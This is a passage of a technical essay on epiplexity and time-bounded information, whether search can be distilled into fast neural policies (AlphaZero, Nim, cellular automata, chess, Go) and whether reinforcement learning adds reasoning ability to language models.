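Suppose the rules, training program and seeds come to 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. The weights take up 883 million bits, about 1,100 times as many, but their shortest description has at most one bit for every 35 parameters. An ordinary file compressor could not shrink the weights nearly this much, because it would have to reconstruct the training program from them.

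The seeds can make the bound much larger. A pseudorandom generator needs a seed of only a few dozen bytes. But if an engineer set the starting weights from physical noise, at 32 bits each, s would grow to 110 megabytes, and the bound would no longer guarantee that the weights have a short description. The extra bits would record only the noise. They would have no mutual information with any opponent's habits, and different noise would usually lead to a different network of about the same strength.

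### Neither result counts time

The 100-kilobyte description is useful only to someone with enough computing power to run it. The network's Kolmogorov complexity would be the same even if AlphaZero's training had taken a billion years. Finzi and colleagues argue that the training program and the network it produces are not equivalent for an observer with limited computation.

Mutual information also doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even though a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

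Finzi and colleagues put a time limit into the definition of information. They fix a limit T and consider every program that can, within that limit, both generate samples of some data and calculate the probability of any sample. Among these programs, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program P in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using P's probabilities. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(X), and the second is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

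Nim illustrates the split. The data in this example are the verdicts, won or lost, for 10,000 random positions with ten piles of 0 to 15 objects. One position in sixteen is lost, so a program that uses only these odds needs 0.337 bits to encode each verdict, or 3,373 bits in all. For illustration, that program is 100 bits long and one that applies the exclusive-or rule is 300 bits long.

| Piles the observer has time to read | Best program | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
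|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Gives the odds | 100 bits | 3,373 bits |
| Ten | Applies exclusive-or | 300 bits | 0 bits |

Reading nine of the ten piles doesn't help an observer predict whether a position is lost, because whatever those piles contain, exactly one of the sixteen possible sizes of the last pile makes it lost. An observer with time to read the last pile too can predict the result for every position.

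Epiplexity also depends on the amount of data. For 500 verdicts, the program that contains only the odds takes 100 + 169 = 269 bits in total, less than the 300 bits needed with the rule. Even an observer with time to read all ten piles then does better without the rule, and the epiplexity falls to 100 bits. With more data, a longer program can save more bits than it adds.

### Computation can create randomness

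Theorems about *pseudorandom generators* give the clearest proof that a fixed computation can increase information in this sense. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random one by more than a tiny margin. A test is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that these generators exist, although modern cryptography depends on them.

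Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Its output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, because there are only 2^256 possible seeds. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a fast observer, an n-bit output has a time-bounded entropy of at least n − 2 − nε, where ε is a margin. If ε is negligible, this lower bound is almost a million bits.

The proof turns a good compressor into a test for randomness. At most one in 2^t truly random strings can have a code t bits shorter than the string. If a fast program regularly gave the generator's outputs such short codes, anyone could distinguish them from random strings by checking the code length. The definition of a pseudorandom generator rules this out, so no fast program can save more than a bit or two on average.

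The output's epiplexity, however, is at most c + nε, which is nearly constant. The computation has created a lot of apparent randomness but almost no structure, so the theorem doesn't explain AlphaZero. It does show that, if pseudorandom generators exist, a deterministic process can create information for observers with limited time.

### Measuring structure during training

Nobody can search every program for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their easier method, *prequential* estimation, uses only the training curve. Suppose a network trains on four batches of 1,000 tokens and needs 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits per token to predict each batch before training on it. Recording all four batches this way takes 12,000 bits. If the finished network needs 2 bits per token, recording the same data with it would take 8,000 bits. The estimate for the network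 is the difference, 4,000 bits, which is the area between the training curve and its final level.

This method is not rigorous. Both totals are upper limits on the shortest descriptions, so subtracting one from the other may not give an upper limit. If a better code could record the data in 6,000 bits given the network, the true difference might be 6,000 bits instead of 4,000. The subtraction also relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity that fails under a time limit, so even if the length were correct, there might be no program of that length that runs in time.

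Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the rigorous method. A teacher network trains on the real data, while a student network trains on samples that the student itself proposes. At each step:

1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches, using a random seed that the sender and receiver share.
2. The sender picks one by a rule which ensures that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution.
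3. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen batch.
4. The sender and receiver each train their copy of the student on that batch.

The receiver ends up with the same student as the sender without having the teacher. The length of each message is roughly the number of extra bits needed to record the teacher's samples in a code designed for the student rather than for the teacher. If the two networks' predictions agree, the message needs almost no bits, however unpredictable the data are.

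The 1.49 bits that the network gained from its search of moves A, B and C are a difference of the same kind, with the search as the teacher. A receiver with time to repeat that search wouldn't need a message, because the rules and the current network determine the result, but one without that time would need about 1.49 bits for each move sampled from the search's policy.

For networks with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than a prequential code for the training data. Language models trained with the usual balance of size and data compressed to about one bit per parameter. At that rate, AlphaZero's network would need 3.5 megabytes, far less than its 110-megabyte file but still 35 times the size of the illustrative program. The rate may be quite different for a game-playing network. It can also change with size,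 since larger language models compressed to fewer bits in total for the same accuracy.

Finzi and colleagues report that the prequential estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one, but that the two rank similar datasets in much the same order. They recommend the prequential estimate for rough comparisons, because requential coding typically takes 2 to 10 times as long.

### Three rules of almost equal length

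An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them.

Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules.

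| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Left neighbour exclusive-or (cell or right neighbour) | High | Low |
| 54 | Cell exclusive-or (left neighbour or right neighbour) | Medium | High |

Rule 15 moves the row one place to the right at each step and flips every value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the network only has to copy each cell from 48 places to its left, which it learned quickly. The networks made no progress on rule 30, but kept improving slowly on rule 54 as they received more computation.

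Rules 30 and 54 use the same operations and differ only in where each cell appears in the formula. Their datasets took about the same amount of computation to generate. We therefore can't tell how much structure a network can learn from a program's output by measuring the program's length or how much computation it does.

Rule 30 also shows that how predictable a sequence is depends on the observer. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, reports that a 74.5-bit program can produce the first 500 values of Rule 30's centre column. An observer with that program and enough time can predict the whole column.

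In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells. Hiding cells adds very little to the program that generates the data, but it makes prediction much harder because the network has to work out the hidden values from the part of the answer it has already seen. Epiplexity rose as they hid more cells, so the network had to learn a computation that the generating program never performs.

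### When more time shortens the program

Finzi and colleagues then trained networks to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54. Some had to give the final row directly, while others wrote out the row after every four steps so they could apply the rule a little at a time. The researchers counted the extra rows in both the computation and the code length.

At small compute budgets, the networks that answered directly gave the shortest total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the networks that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the total description became much shorter while the epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

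The likely explanation is that a network without time to follow every step has to learn shortcuts. Rule 54 produces *gliders*, small patterns that travel along the row and change in regular ways when they collide. A long list of gliders and collisions can replace much of the step-by-step calculation. A network with enough time can apply the short rule repeatedly and doesn't need the list. This is an interpretation of the code lengths, and examining the networks' internal workings would test it more directly.

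In Appendix F, Finzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AlphaZero. A short program can play perfectly by minimax search to the end of the game, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. They conclude that the training process produced the information in the network, even though the best strategy contains little information for an observer with unlimited computation.

The rule 54 experiment makes this explanation plausible, but the appendix doesn't measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. Any measurement would depend heavily on the time limit. If the data are the network's own choices of move and the limit is long enough to repeat the training, the 100-kilobyte program can predict every choice, so the epiplexity is at most about 100 kilobytes. It can be larger only if the limit is shorter.

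*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated markets. A learner that sees only the simulated prices may have a lot of structure to discover, but the amount of that structure, measured as epiplexity, can fall sharply if the learner receives the simulator's code. The rules of chess are equivalent to that code, and players already know them but don't have time to work out all their consequences.

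### What remains unproved

The theorems about structure are much weaker than those about randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then so do data whose epiplexity grows with their length. But the proof guarantees growth only in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so doubling the data adds a fixed number of bits. For a trillion bits of data, the logarithm is about 40, while trained networks seem to hold millions of bits. The proof also gives no specific example of such data.

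The claim that matters for AlphaZero is that a short program can generate data whose epiplexity greatly exceeds the program's own length. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that the excess has no fixed limit, even for observers with somewhat more time than the generating program, but they haven't proved it. Their experiments support the claim but don't settle it, because a measured code length shows only that one description of that length exists, and a shorter program might do the same job just as fast. For example, a network trained on Nim could need thousands of parameters to approximate what Bouton's rule does in a few lines, and anyone who didn't know the rule would overestimate the epiplexity. A similarly short rule for chess seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out.

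Epiplexity also doesn't measure usefulness. A list of rule 54's gliders might have far more epiplexity than the exclusive-or rule, but the list wouldn't help Alice win a game of Nim. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

Epiplexity may still be a helpful guide when the eventual task is unknown. In one experiment, networks were trained on chess games recorded in one of two formats. One format gave the moves and then the final board. The other gave the board first, so the network had to work out how the position might have come about, and this format had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two kinds of network solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the board first were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

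Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the same pattern in text. They trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks. With only five points, the true correlation could be much weaker. They also used estimated epiplexity to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's average accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 42.2% for ordinary sampling, so the measure seems useful, though the gain is small.

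### Logical depth and usable information

In 1988, Charles Bennett defined the *logical depth* of an object as the number of steps that a program of nearly the shortest possible length takes to produce it. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, because the short program that produces them takes a long time to run. A truly random string is shallow, because a program that just contains the string and prints it is already nearly as short as possible.

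Logical depth reflects the large amount of computation that went into the network, but it doesn't distinguish structure that a fast observer can use from apparent noise. A million digits of pi, starting at the distant place that Carol bet on, are probably very deep, but they could have almost no epiplexity because they look random to anyone without time to calculate them.

*Usable information*, which Xu and colleagues introduced, measures how much an input helps a limited set of predictors. They call this set V, and it might contain every network of a certain size. In the notation of *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), the usable information that X holds about Y is

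I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the smallest average number of bits that any predictor in V needs to record Y without being given X, and the second is the smallest average when the predictor is given X. Without limits on V, usable information equals mutual information.

In the Nim example, suppose V contains only predictors that read at most nine inputs. The ten piles then hold 0.337 − 0.337 = 0 bits of usable information about the verdict. If Alice adds the exclusive-or of all ten piles as another input, a predictor can read that alone and make no mistakes. The usable information rises to 0.337 bits, while the mutual information stays at 0.337 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text increases its usable information in the same way.

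Usable information therefore describes search well, because search adds to each position a recommended move that is much easier for the network to use than the rules. It describes training less well. If V contains every possible setting of a network's parameters, it includes the trained network before training begins, so training doesn't change the usable information in a position. Finzi and colleagues make the related criticism that the measure limits the time to run a predictor but not the time to find it. Computational closure has the same weakness.

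### Did information grow, or only access to it?

All these results are consistent with the view that the amount of information never changed. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that processing data can increase usable information without violating the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information more usable. On this view, AlphaZero's training gave the network access to information that the rules already contained.

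Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, develop a similar idea for problems with a verifier. A solver with unlimited time can try every possible answer until the verifier accepts one, so learning can make it faster but not more accurate. By the classical measures, the training data then provide no information about the task.

This objection is correct about facts that the rules don't determine, such as an opponent's habits. But we can also measure access to information in bits. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the AlphaZero network. The size of her message depends on how much computation Bob can do before his first game.

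| What Bob has time to do | What Alice sends | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the self-play and training | Rules, training program and seeds | 100 kilobytes |
| Train a network, but not repeat the self-play | A requential code | 3.5 megabytes |
| Start playing at once | The parameters, rounded to 4 bits each | 14 megabytes |

The second and third sizes are based on compression rates for language models, and both methods may give Bob a network slightly different from the original. The figures could be well off, but Alice must tell Bob more when he has less time. Even if she had given him only access, she would still have had to send megabytes.

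In a closely related result, Achille and Soatto prove that training data can speed up a solver by a factor of at most 2^I, where I is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. Ten bits can make the solver about a thousand times faster. Data from a 100-kilobyte program can shorten the description of any solution by at most about 800,000 bits, which still permits a speed-up of 2^800,000. The short length of the rules and training program therefore places no practical limit on how much time self-play can save.

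Silva proves a limit on searches that learn about a candidate only from its score. Under certain conditions, each bit of structure built into such a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. The result therefore treats knowledge and saved computation as amounts we can compare in bits. It is a worst-case result, though, and a search is easier when partial progress improves the score. AlphaZero's value estimates are meant to provide that kind of guidance.

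The networks learned a lot from rule 54 and nothing from rule 30, even though in both cases a few bits determine every answer and 48 steps of simple calculation are enough to find it. Rule 54 has shortcuts the networks could learn, but they found none for rule 30. Calling what grew "access" is consistent with these measurements but doesn't explain the difference between the two rules.

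## Which searches resist being turned into a fast policy?

Networks learned rule 54 but made no progress on rule 30, so some searches may have no shortcut for a network to learn. For a few problems, mathematicians have proved that no fast policy can be perfect. More often the obstacle is the network's design, the quality of the search or the choice of training positions, and better engineering might remove it.

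### Chess on larger and larger boards

Complexity theory measures how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. To apply it to chess, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein let the board have n × n squares, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as n grows. In 1981 they proved that computing perfect play on these boards takes exponential time. A fast policy runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A network that compares every square with every other, for example, takes about n⁴ steps. So no fast policy plays perfectly on boards of every size. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983.

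These proofs are unconditional, meaning they don't depend on any unproved hypothesis. They start from a program that nobody can speed up very much. This program, D, takes the code of any other program, runs that program on its own code for an exponential number of steps, and gives the opposite answer. A polynomial-time program finishes within that limit once we pad its code with enough comments, so its answer on its own code differs from D's. No polynomial-time program can therefore match D on every input. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein found a quick way to translate any exponential-time problem, including D's, into a chess position that White can win exactly when the answer is yes. If a fast program could determine which of these positions White can win, we could use it to solve D's problem quickly, which is impossible.

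The result depends on the rules of the game. The proof for chess needs games that can last exponentially many moves, but in real chess a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A similar limit on larger boards makes games short enough that a search needs only polynomial memory. Perfect play then takes more than polynomial time only if P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE, the class solvable with polynomial memory, and nobody has proved that it does. Similarly, Robson's proof doesn't cover versions of Go that forbid players to repeat any earlier position.

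The theorem also concerns a single program that plays on every size of board, whereas engineers train a new network for each game. No one has ruled out that, for each board size, some fairly small network plays perfectly. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), the lower bounds that would settle such questions for general models of computation are far beyond current techniques.

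But no training program could find all these networks in polynomial time. If one did, training each network and then running it would together make a polynomial-time policy for every size, which the theorem rules out. Distillation can at most move the exponential computation into training.

We can conclude very little from this about the ordinary board. Chess on 64 squares has a fixed number of positions, so Shannon's dictionary would give perfect play with one look-up. The growth might become a problem only on much larger boards, and the proof relies on contrived positions that would never come up in a real game.

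### Small, fast and exact

Programmers have built small parts of Shannon's dictionary, called *endgame tablebases*, for positions with only a few pieces. They build them by working backwards from checkmate, much as we filled in the table for Nim.

The Syzygy tablebases take up about 1 gigabyte for positions with up to five pieces, including the kings, about 150 gigabytes for six pieces, and about 18 terabytes for seven. Each additional piece multiplies the size by more than a hundred, so eight pieces would need roughly 2 petabytes. Better compression is unlikely to help much, because the seven-piece tables already use only about a third of a bit for each of their roughly 424 trillion positions.

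Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer who studied chess endgames, called problems like this *semi-hard*. These problems are short to define, but no known solution is both small enough to store and fast enough to use. In chess, a program that searches to the end of the game is small but far too slow, while the table is fast but enormous. Nim isn't semi-hard, because Bouton's rule is small, fast and exact.

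A neural network avoids the difficulty by approximating. At 32 bits per parameter, the largest ChessBench network takes up about 1 gigabyte, the same as the tables for up to five pieces. It can play any position, usually well, but its moves aren't guaranteed to be right.

Whether a problem is semi-hard depends on what counts as a solution. With a king and rook against a lone king, a beginner can learn a few instructions that always win, though often slowly. A tablebase wins in at most 16 moves, and no one knows of comparably short instructions that always find the quickest win. So a search can be hard to distill if we require its exact answers, even when a good enough policy is easy to write down.

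### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The evidence that many search problems outside games, such as scheduling, are hard rests on unproved assumptions. The standard example is *3-SAT*, which has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions called *clauses*. Each clause names a value for each of up to three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its named value. The task is to satisfy every clause. Exhaustive search tries up to 2^n combinations. If P differs from NP, which is an open question, no polynomial-time policy can solve every 3-SAT problem.

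The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH, was a stronger assumption. According to ETH, there is some fixed c > 0 for which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs that this is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which is a polynomial multiplied by

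2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. As n grows, this exponent eventually drops below cn, however small c is. The stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, fell too, because it implies ETH. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported that there was now a simpler refutation.

The results that lost their support are mostly about exactly how slow a search has to be. One example is the search for a *clique*, a group of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. ETH implied that finding the largest clique among n points takes exponential time. It also implied that finding a clique of k points can't be much faster than trying every group of k points, because the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to k.

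Brunner, Demaine and Frei (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds, if not thousands, of published bounds relied on ETH. They show that many of these survive in a weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent is only slightly smaller than n. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) instead derives bounds from the assumption that no algorithm can find cliques of k points in time that grows as the same power of n for every k.

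The refutation affects neither the theorem about chess, which needed no hypothesis, nor the conclusion that no polynomial-time policy solves all of 3-SAT unless P equals NP. But it weakens a common argument for other conjectures of this kind, which is that many people have tried and failed to find a much faster method. That was also true of 3-SAT. One such conjecture is that *3SUM*, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, can't be solved in much fewer than n² steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft, which its author now calls dated, that gave those failed attempts as the first reason for believing the conjecture.

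The refutation also doesn't make any real search faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The formula also suggests that the saving is small. Even if C were 1, a problem with 2^100 variables would keep about two thirds of the original exponent.

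### A one-line definition with no small procedure

The theorem about chess leaves open whether a small network could exist for each board size. A proof from November 2026 rules out the equivalent for one arithmetic problem.

The problem is to compute the *permanent* of an n × n grid of numbers. We choose one number from each row, never taking two from the same column, and multiply them. The permanent is the sum of these products over all such choices. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The *determinant* uses the same products but subtracts half of them, giving ad − bc here. The subtraction allows a shortcut called elimination, which computes the determinant in about n³ steps.

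In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured, in effect, that the permanent has no such shortcut, a conjecture now written VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of it on 23 November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). No procedure computes the permanent with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, even if the procedure can be different for each n. Computing the determinant of a 20 × 20 grid takes a few thousand steps. The permanent of the same grid is defined as a sum of 2.4 × 10^18 products, and a well-known faster formula still takes about 20 million steps.

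The proof covers only procedures that add and multiply and give exact answers. A neural network can also compare numbers, and it is allowed to be slightly wrong. The proof therefore doesn't rule out fast procedures that approximate the permanent well. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda had already found a polynomial-time method, based on random sampling, that does this for any grid without negative numbers.

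### Too few steps in one pass

Each layer of a network works on the results of the layer before, so a 15-layer network can carry out only about 15 dependent steps, however large the problem. This could be a difficulty in Nim. If the pile sizes are written in binary, the winner depends on the *parity* of each column (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s), so the network has to take every pile into account.

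Riis proved that one simplified type of network can't play perfect Nim on boards of every size. In this type, the number of layers stays fixed as the board grows, the number of neurons grows only polynomially, and a limited number of active inputs is always enough to switch a neuron on. Such a neuron works like a list of small patterns, any one of which activates it. A theorem from the 1980s shows that networks of this kind can't compute parity for inputs of every length.

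A single list of patterns grows very quickly as piles are added. To recognise an odd number of 1s in one binary column of ten piles, every pattern has to specify all ten digits, because one unknown digit could change the answer. The list therefore needs 512 patterns for ten piles and about 550 billion for forty.

Ordinary neural networks can avoid this limit. A neuron can add up all its inputs and compare the total with a threshold that grows with the board, and a few layers of such neurons can compute parity. Riis says the theorem concerns what a network can represent, not what it can learn in training. In earlier experiments, Riis and Bei Zhou found that AlphaZero-style training got worse as Nim boards grew, but the theorem doesn't establish that parity caused this.

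One way round the barrier is to show the network the previous board as well as the current one. Suppose a player has left piles of 1, 4 and 5, a safe combination, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 2. The exclusive or of 5 and 2 is 7, so the player has to change another pile to its exclusive or with 7. For the 4, that gives 3, and cutting the 4 to 3 leaves 1, 3 and 2, which is safe again. The network has to examine only what changed. Riis tested this with 20 piles and a million training examples. The network that saw both boards learned to restore safe positions, while the one that saw only the current board rarely did.

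In Nim, the previous board does not affect which moves are legal or good, so in the classical sense it adds no information about the best move. It helps only by saving computation.

The network can also read the piles one at a time and keep a running result. For piles of 3, 4 and 5, the results are 3, 7 and 2. Each update is simple, but the number of updates grows with the number of piles, so the network is no longer limited to a fixed number of steps.

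A language model does something similar when it writes out its reasoning. It produces one token in each pass through its layers, and later passes can read that token, so the text carries intermediate results back to the first layer. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to 50,000 dependent steps. In 2024 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that idealised transformers writing a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

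But a model that needs more tokens for larger problems isn't a fast policy. If a developer then trains it to answer without those tokens, it again has only its layers to compute with. This may be partly why Qwen3-4B coloured graphs so badly after training with all its reasoning hidden.

### A search that would not distil

Distillation can also fail when the search is short and there is no obvious limit on what the network can represent. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) trained networks to play Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck over a series of fights. At the highest standard difficulty, the networks won 62–77% of games without search, depending on the character they played, compared with 11–20% for people who uploaded their results to a community site. Adding search in the hardest fights raised the networks' win rates by 2.7 to 5.8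 percentage points.

The researchers tried four times to train this gain into a network, and none kept it. In one attempt, they continued training the network for a character called the Fool while pulling its move probabilities towards those of the search. After 619 updates, its win rate without search had changed by −0.1 points (95% interval −3.3 to +3.1).

That interval is wide compared with the gain the training was meant to keep. On a fresh set of games, search added 4.2 points for the Fool, so the network could have learned half of that gain without the test detecting it. The attempt was also short compared with the Fool's ordinary training, which ran for more than 23,000 updates. Chen and colleagues say they have yet to try longer or controlled runs.

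In the same project, distillation itself did work for another character, the Defect. A network trained to match the average of several earlier versions of itself won 3.5 points more than the version it started from. The search may have been a poor teacher. It ran only when the network gave its top move a probability below 90%, and for two of the characters it changed only about a tenth of the decisions it examined. A game with the Defect takes about 800 decisions, so luck can easily hide the effect of a few corrections.

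A longer search would not have given the policy much better training targets. In tests on the final fights, increasing simulations from 32 to 128 or 256 made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network's value estimates, which the search relies on, are the limit. In Braun's chess program, by contrast, the first 100 simulations added about 800 Elo.

Part of a stronger search's advantage can't be distilled, because it depends on facts the player can't see. Chen and colleagues took 241 positions from games the Defect's network had lost in the last two fights and replayed them with new random draws. A solver that knew the coming draws won both fights from 79% of the positions, while the network won from 41%. A policy that can't see those draws can't reliably copy the solver's decisions, however long it trains. The researchers don't know how much of the gap better play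 could close without that knowledge.

### Positions that training rarely visited

In chess, the network's input includes everything that matters, but the network may still fail in positions unlike those it trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's choice of move, after removing positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those where White has three queens or one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up less than half a percent of the data. They then tested the network on such positions and on much stranger ones with up to 15 white knights.

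| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network nearly always moved the pieces legally, even in positions it played badly. The figures for games with extra pieces may understate its skill, because a player with three queens can often win in several ways, and choosing a different one from Stockfish isn't a mistake. Most puzzles have only one good move, and on puzzles the unusual pieces lowered the network's score by only about three points.

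The network did worse over whole games of Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. In tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished 115 Elo above skill level 2 in ordinary chess but 124 Elo below it in Chess960. Stockfish chooses its moves by search in both games, so an unfamiliar opening affects its play little.

The network also played people on Lichess, where its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so Chess960 handicaps both sides.

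In Go, opponents can create such weaknesses deliberately, starting from the normal empty board. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, an open-source program that trains by self-play and is far stronger than any human player. KataGo has trouble judging groups of stones that form a ring. In the *cyclic attack*, the opponent gets KataGo to build such a ring and then captures it, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. An attacking program from earlier research won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. Human experts can also carry out the attack, and even a novice can easily learn to defend against it.

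KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting some self-play games from positions with the pattern. From December 2022, these made up 0.08% of training games, and later a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it. They also tried their own repair, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

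| Repaired version of KataGo | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the pattern, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

All three attackers won with variations of the cyclic attack. The variations after the nine rounds look much alike to a person and are about equally easy for a person to defend against, but the network's defence against one didn't reliably work against the next. Training an attacker also takes relatively little computation. Another attacker beat the last version in 81% of games at 512 simulations, after less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo.

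Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer didn't help either, so the researchers suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets an opponent who tries to build these rings, and if both sides misjudge them in the same way, neither learns from the mistake. This is a more severe version of the mismatch in positions that weakens networks trained on a search's games.

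Search reduces the problem, since the attackers win less often as KataGo searches more. But the search scores positions with the same network, so it repeats the network's error until it goes deep enough to reach the capture. The strongest attack on the May 2024 version often won even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move.

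## Does training language models to reason add capability or bring out what they had?

KataGo could not learn to defend against attacks that rarely came up in its own games. Language models that learn from their own attempts at a problem face a similar limit, because training can reward only solutions that they sometimes write.

The standard method for training language models to reason is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a verifier checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The attempts and checks act as a search, and training distils its results into a single attempt, as in expert iteration. But AlphaZero's network started with random weights, while a base model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including many worked solutions. If it reasons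 better after this training, the training may have added an ability or brought out one the model already had.

### From a rare success to a reliable one

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. Someone with a verifier can usually get the right answer from 256 attempts, even before the training. If training raises the success rate to 90%, one attempt is usually enough, but pass@256 can rise only from 92% to 100%.

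Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, so training can raise the average for small k while lowering it for large k. Suppose a base model has a 1% success rate on each of 100 problems, and training makes it solve 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. The average success rate with one attempt (pass@1) rises from 1% to 60%, while the rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 92% to 60%.

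In *GRPO*, a common version of the training, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, often eight. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of the eight is correct, it scores about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. Training adjusts the probability of every token in a solution in proportion to that solution's score. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates that this happens 92% of the time when the success rate is 1%. A chess search has the same weakness when the prior of a good move is so low that the search never tries it.

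Zhou also gives the result of an ideal version that learns from every possible solution at once, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. It would change a success rate of p to

p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β = 5, a success rate of 1% becomes 60%. The ideal version raises every success rate between 0 and 1, so it would never lose a problem that the base model could solve. Zhou therefore attributes such losses to training on small samples.

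The claim that a base model could already solve a problem is informative only with a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit. This is computational closure again, and by that standard no training could ever add a capability.

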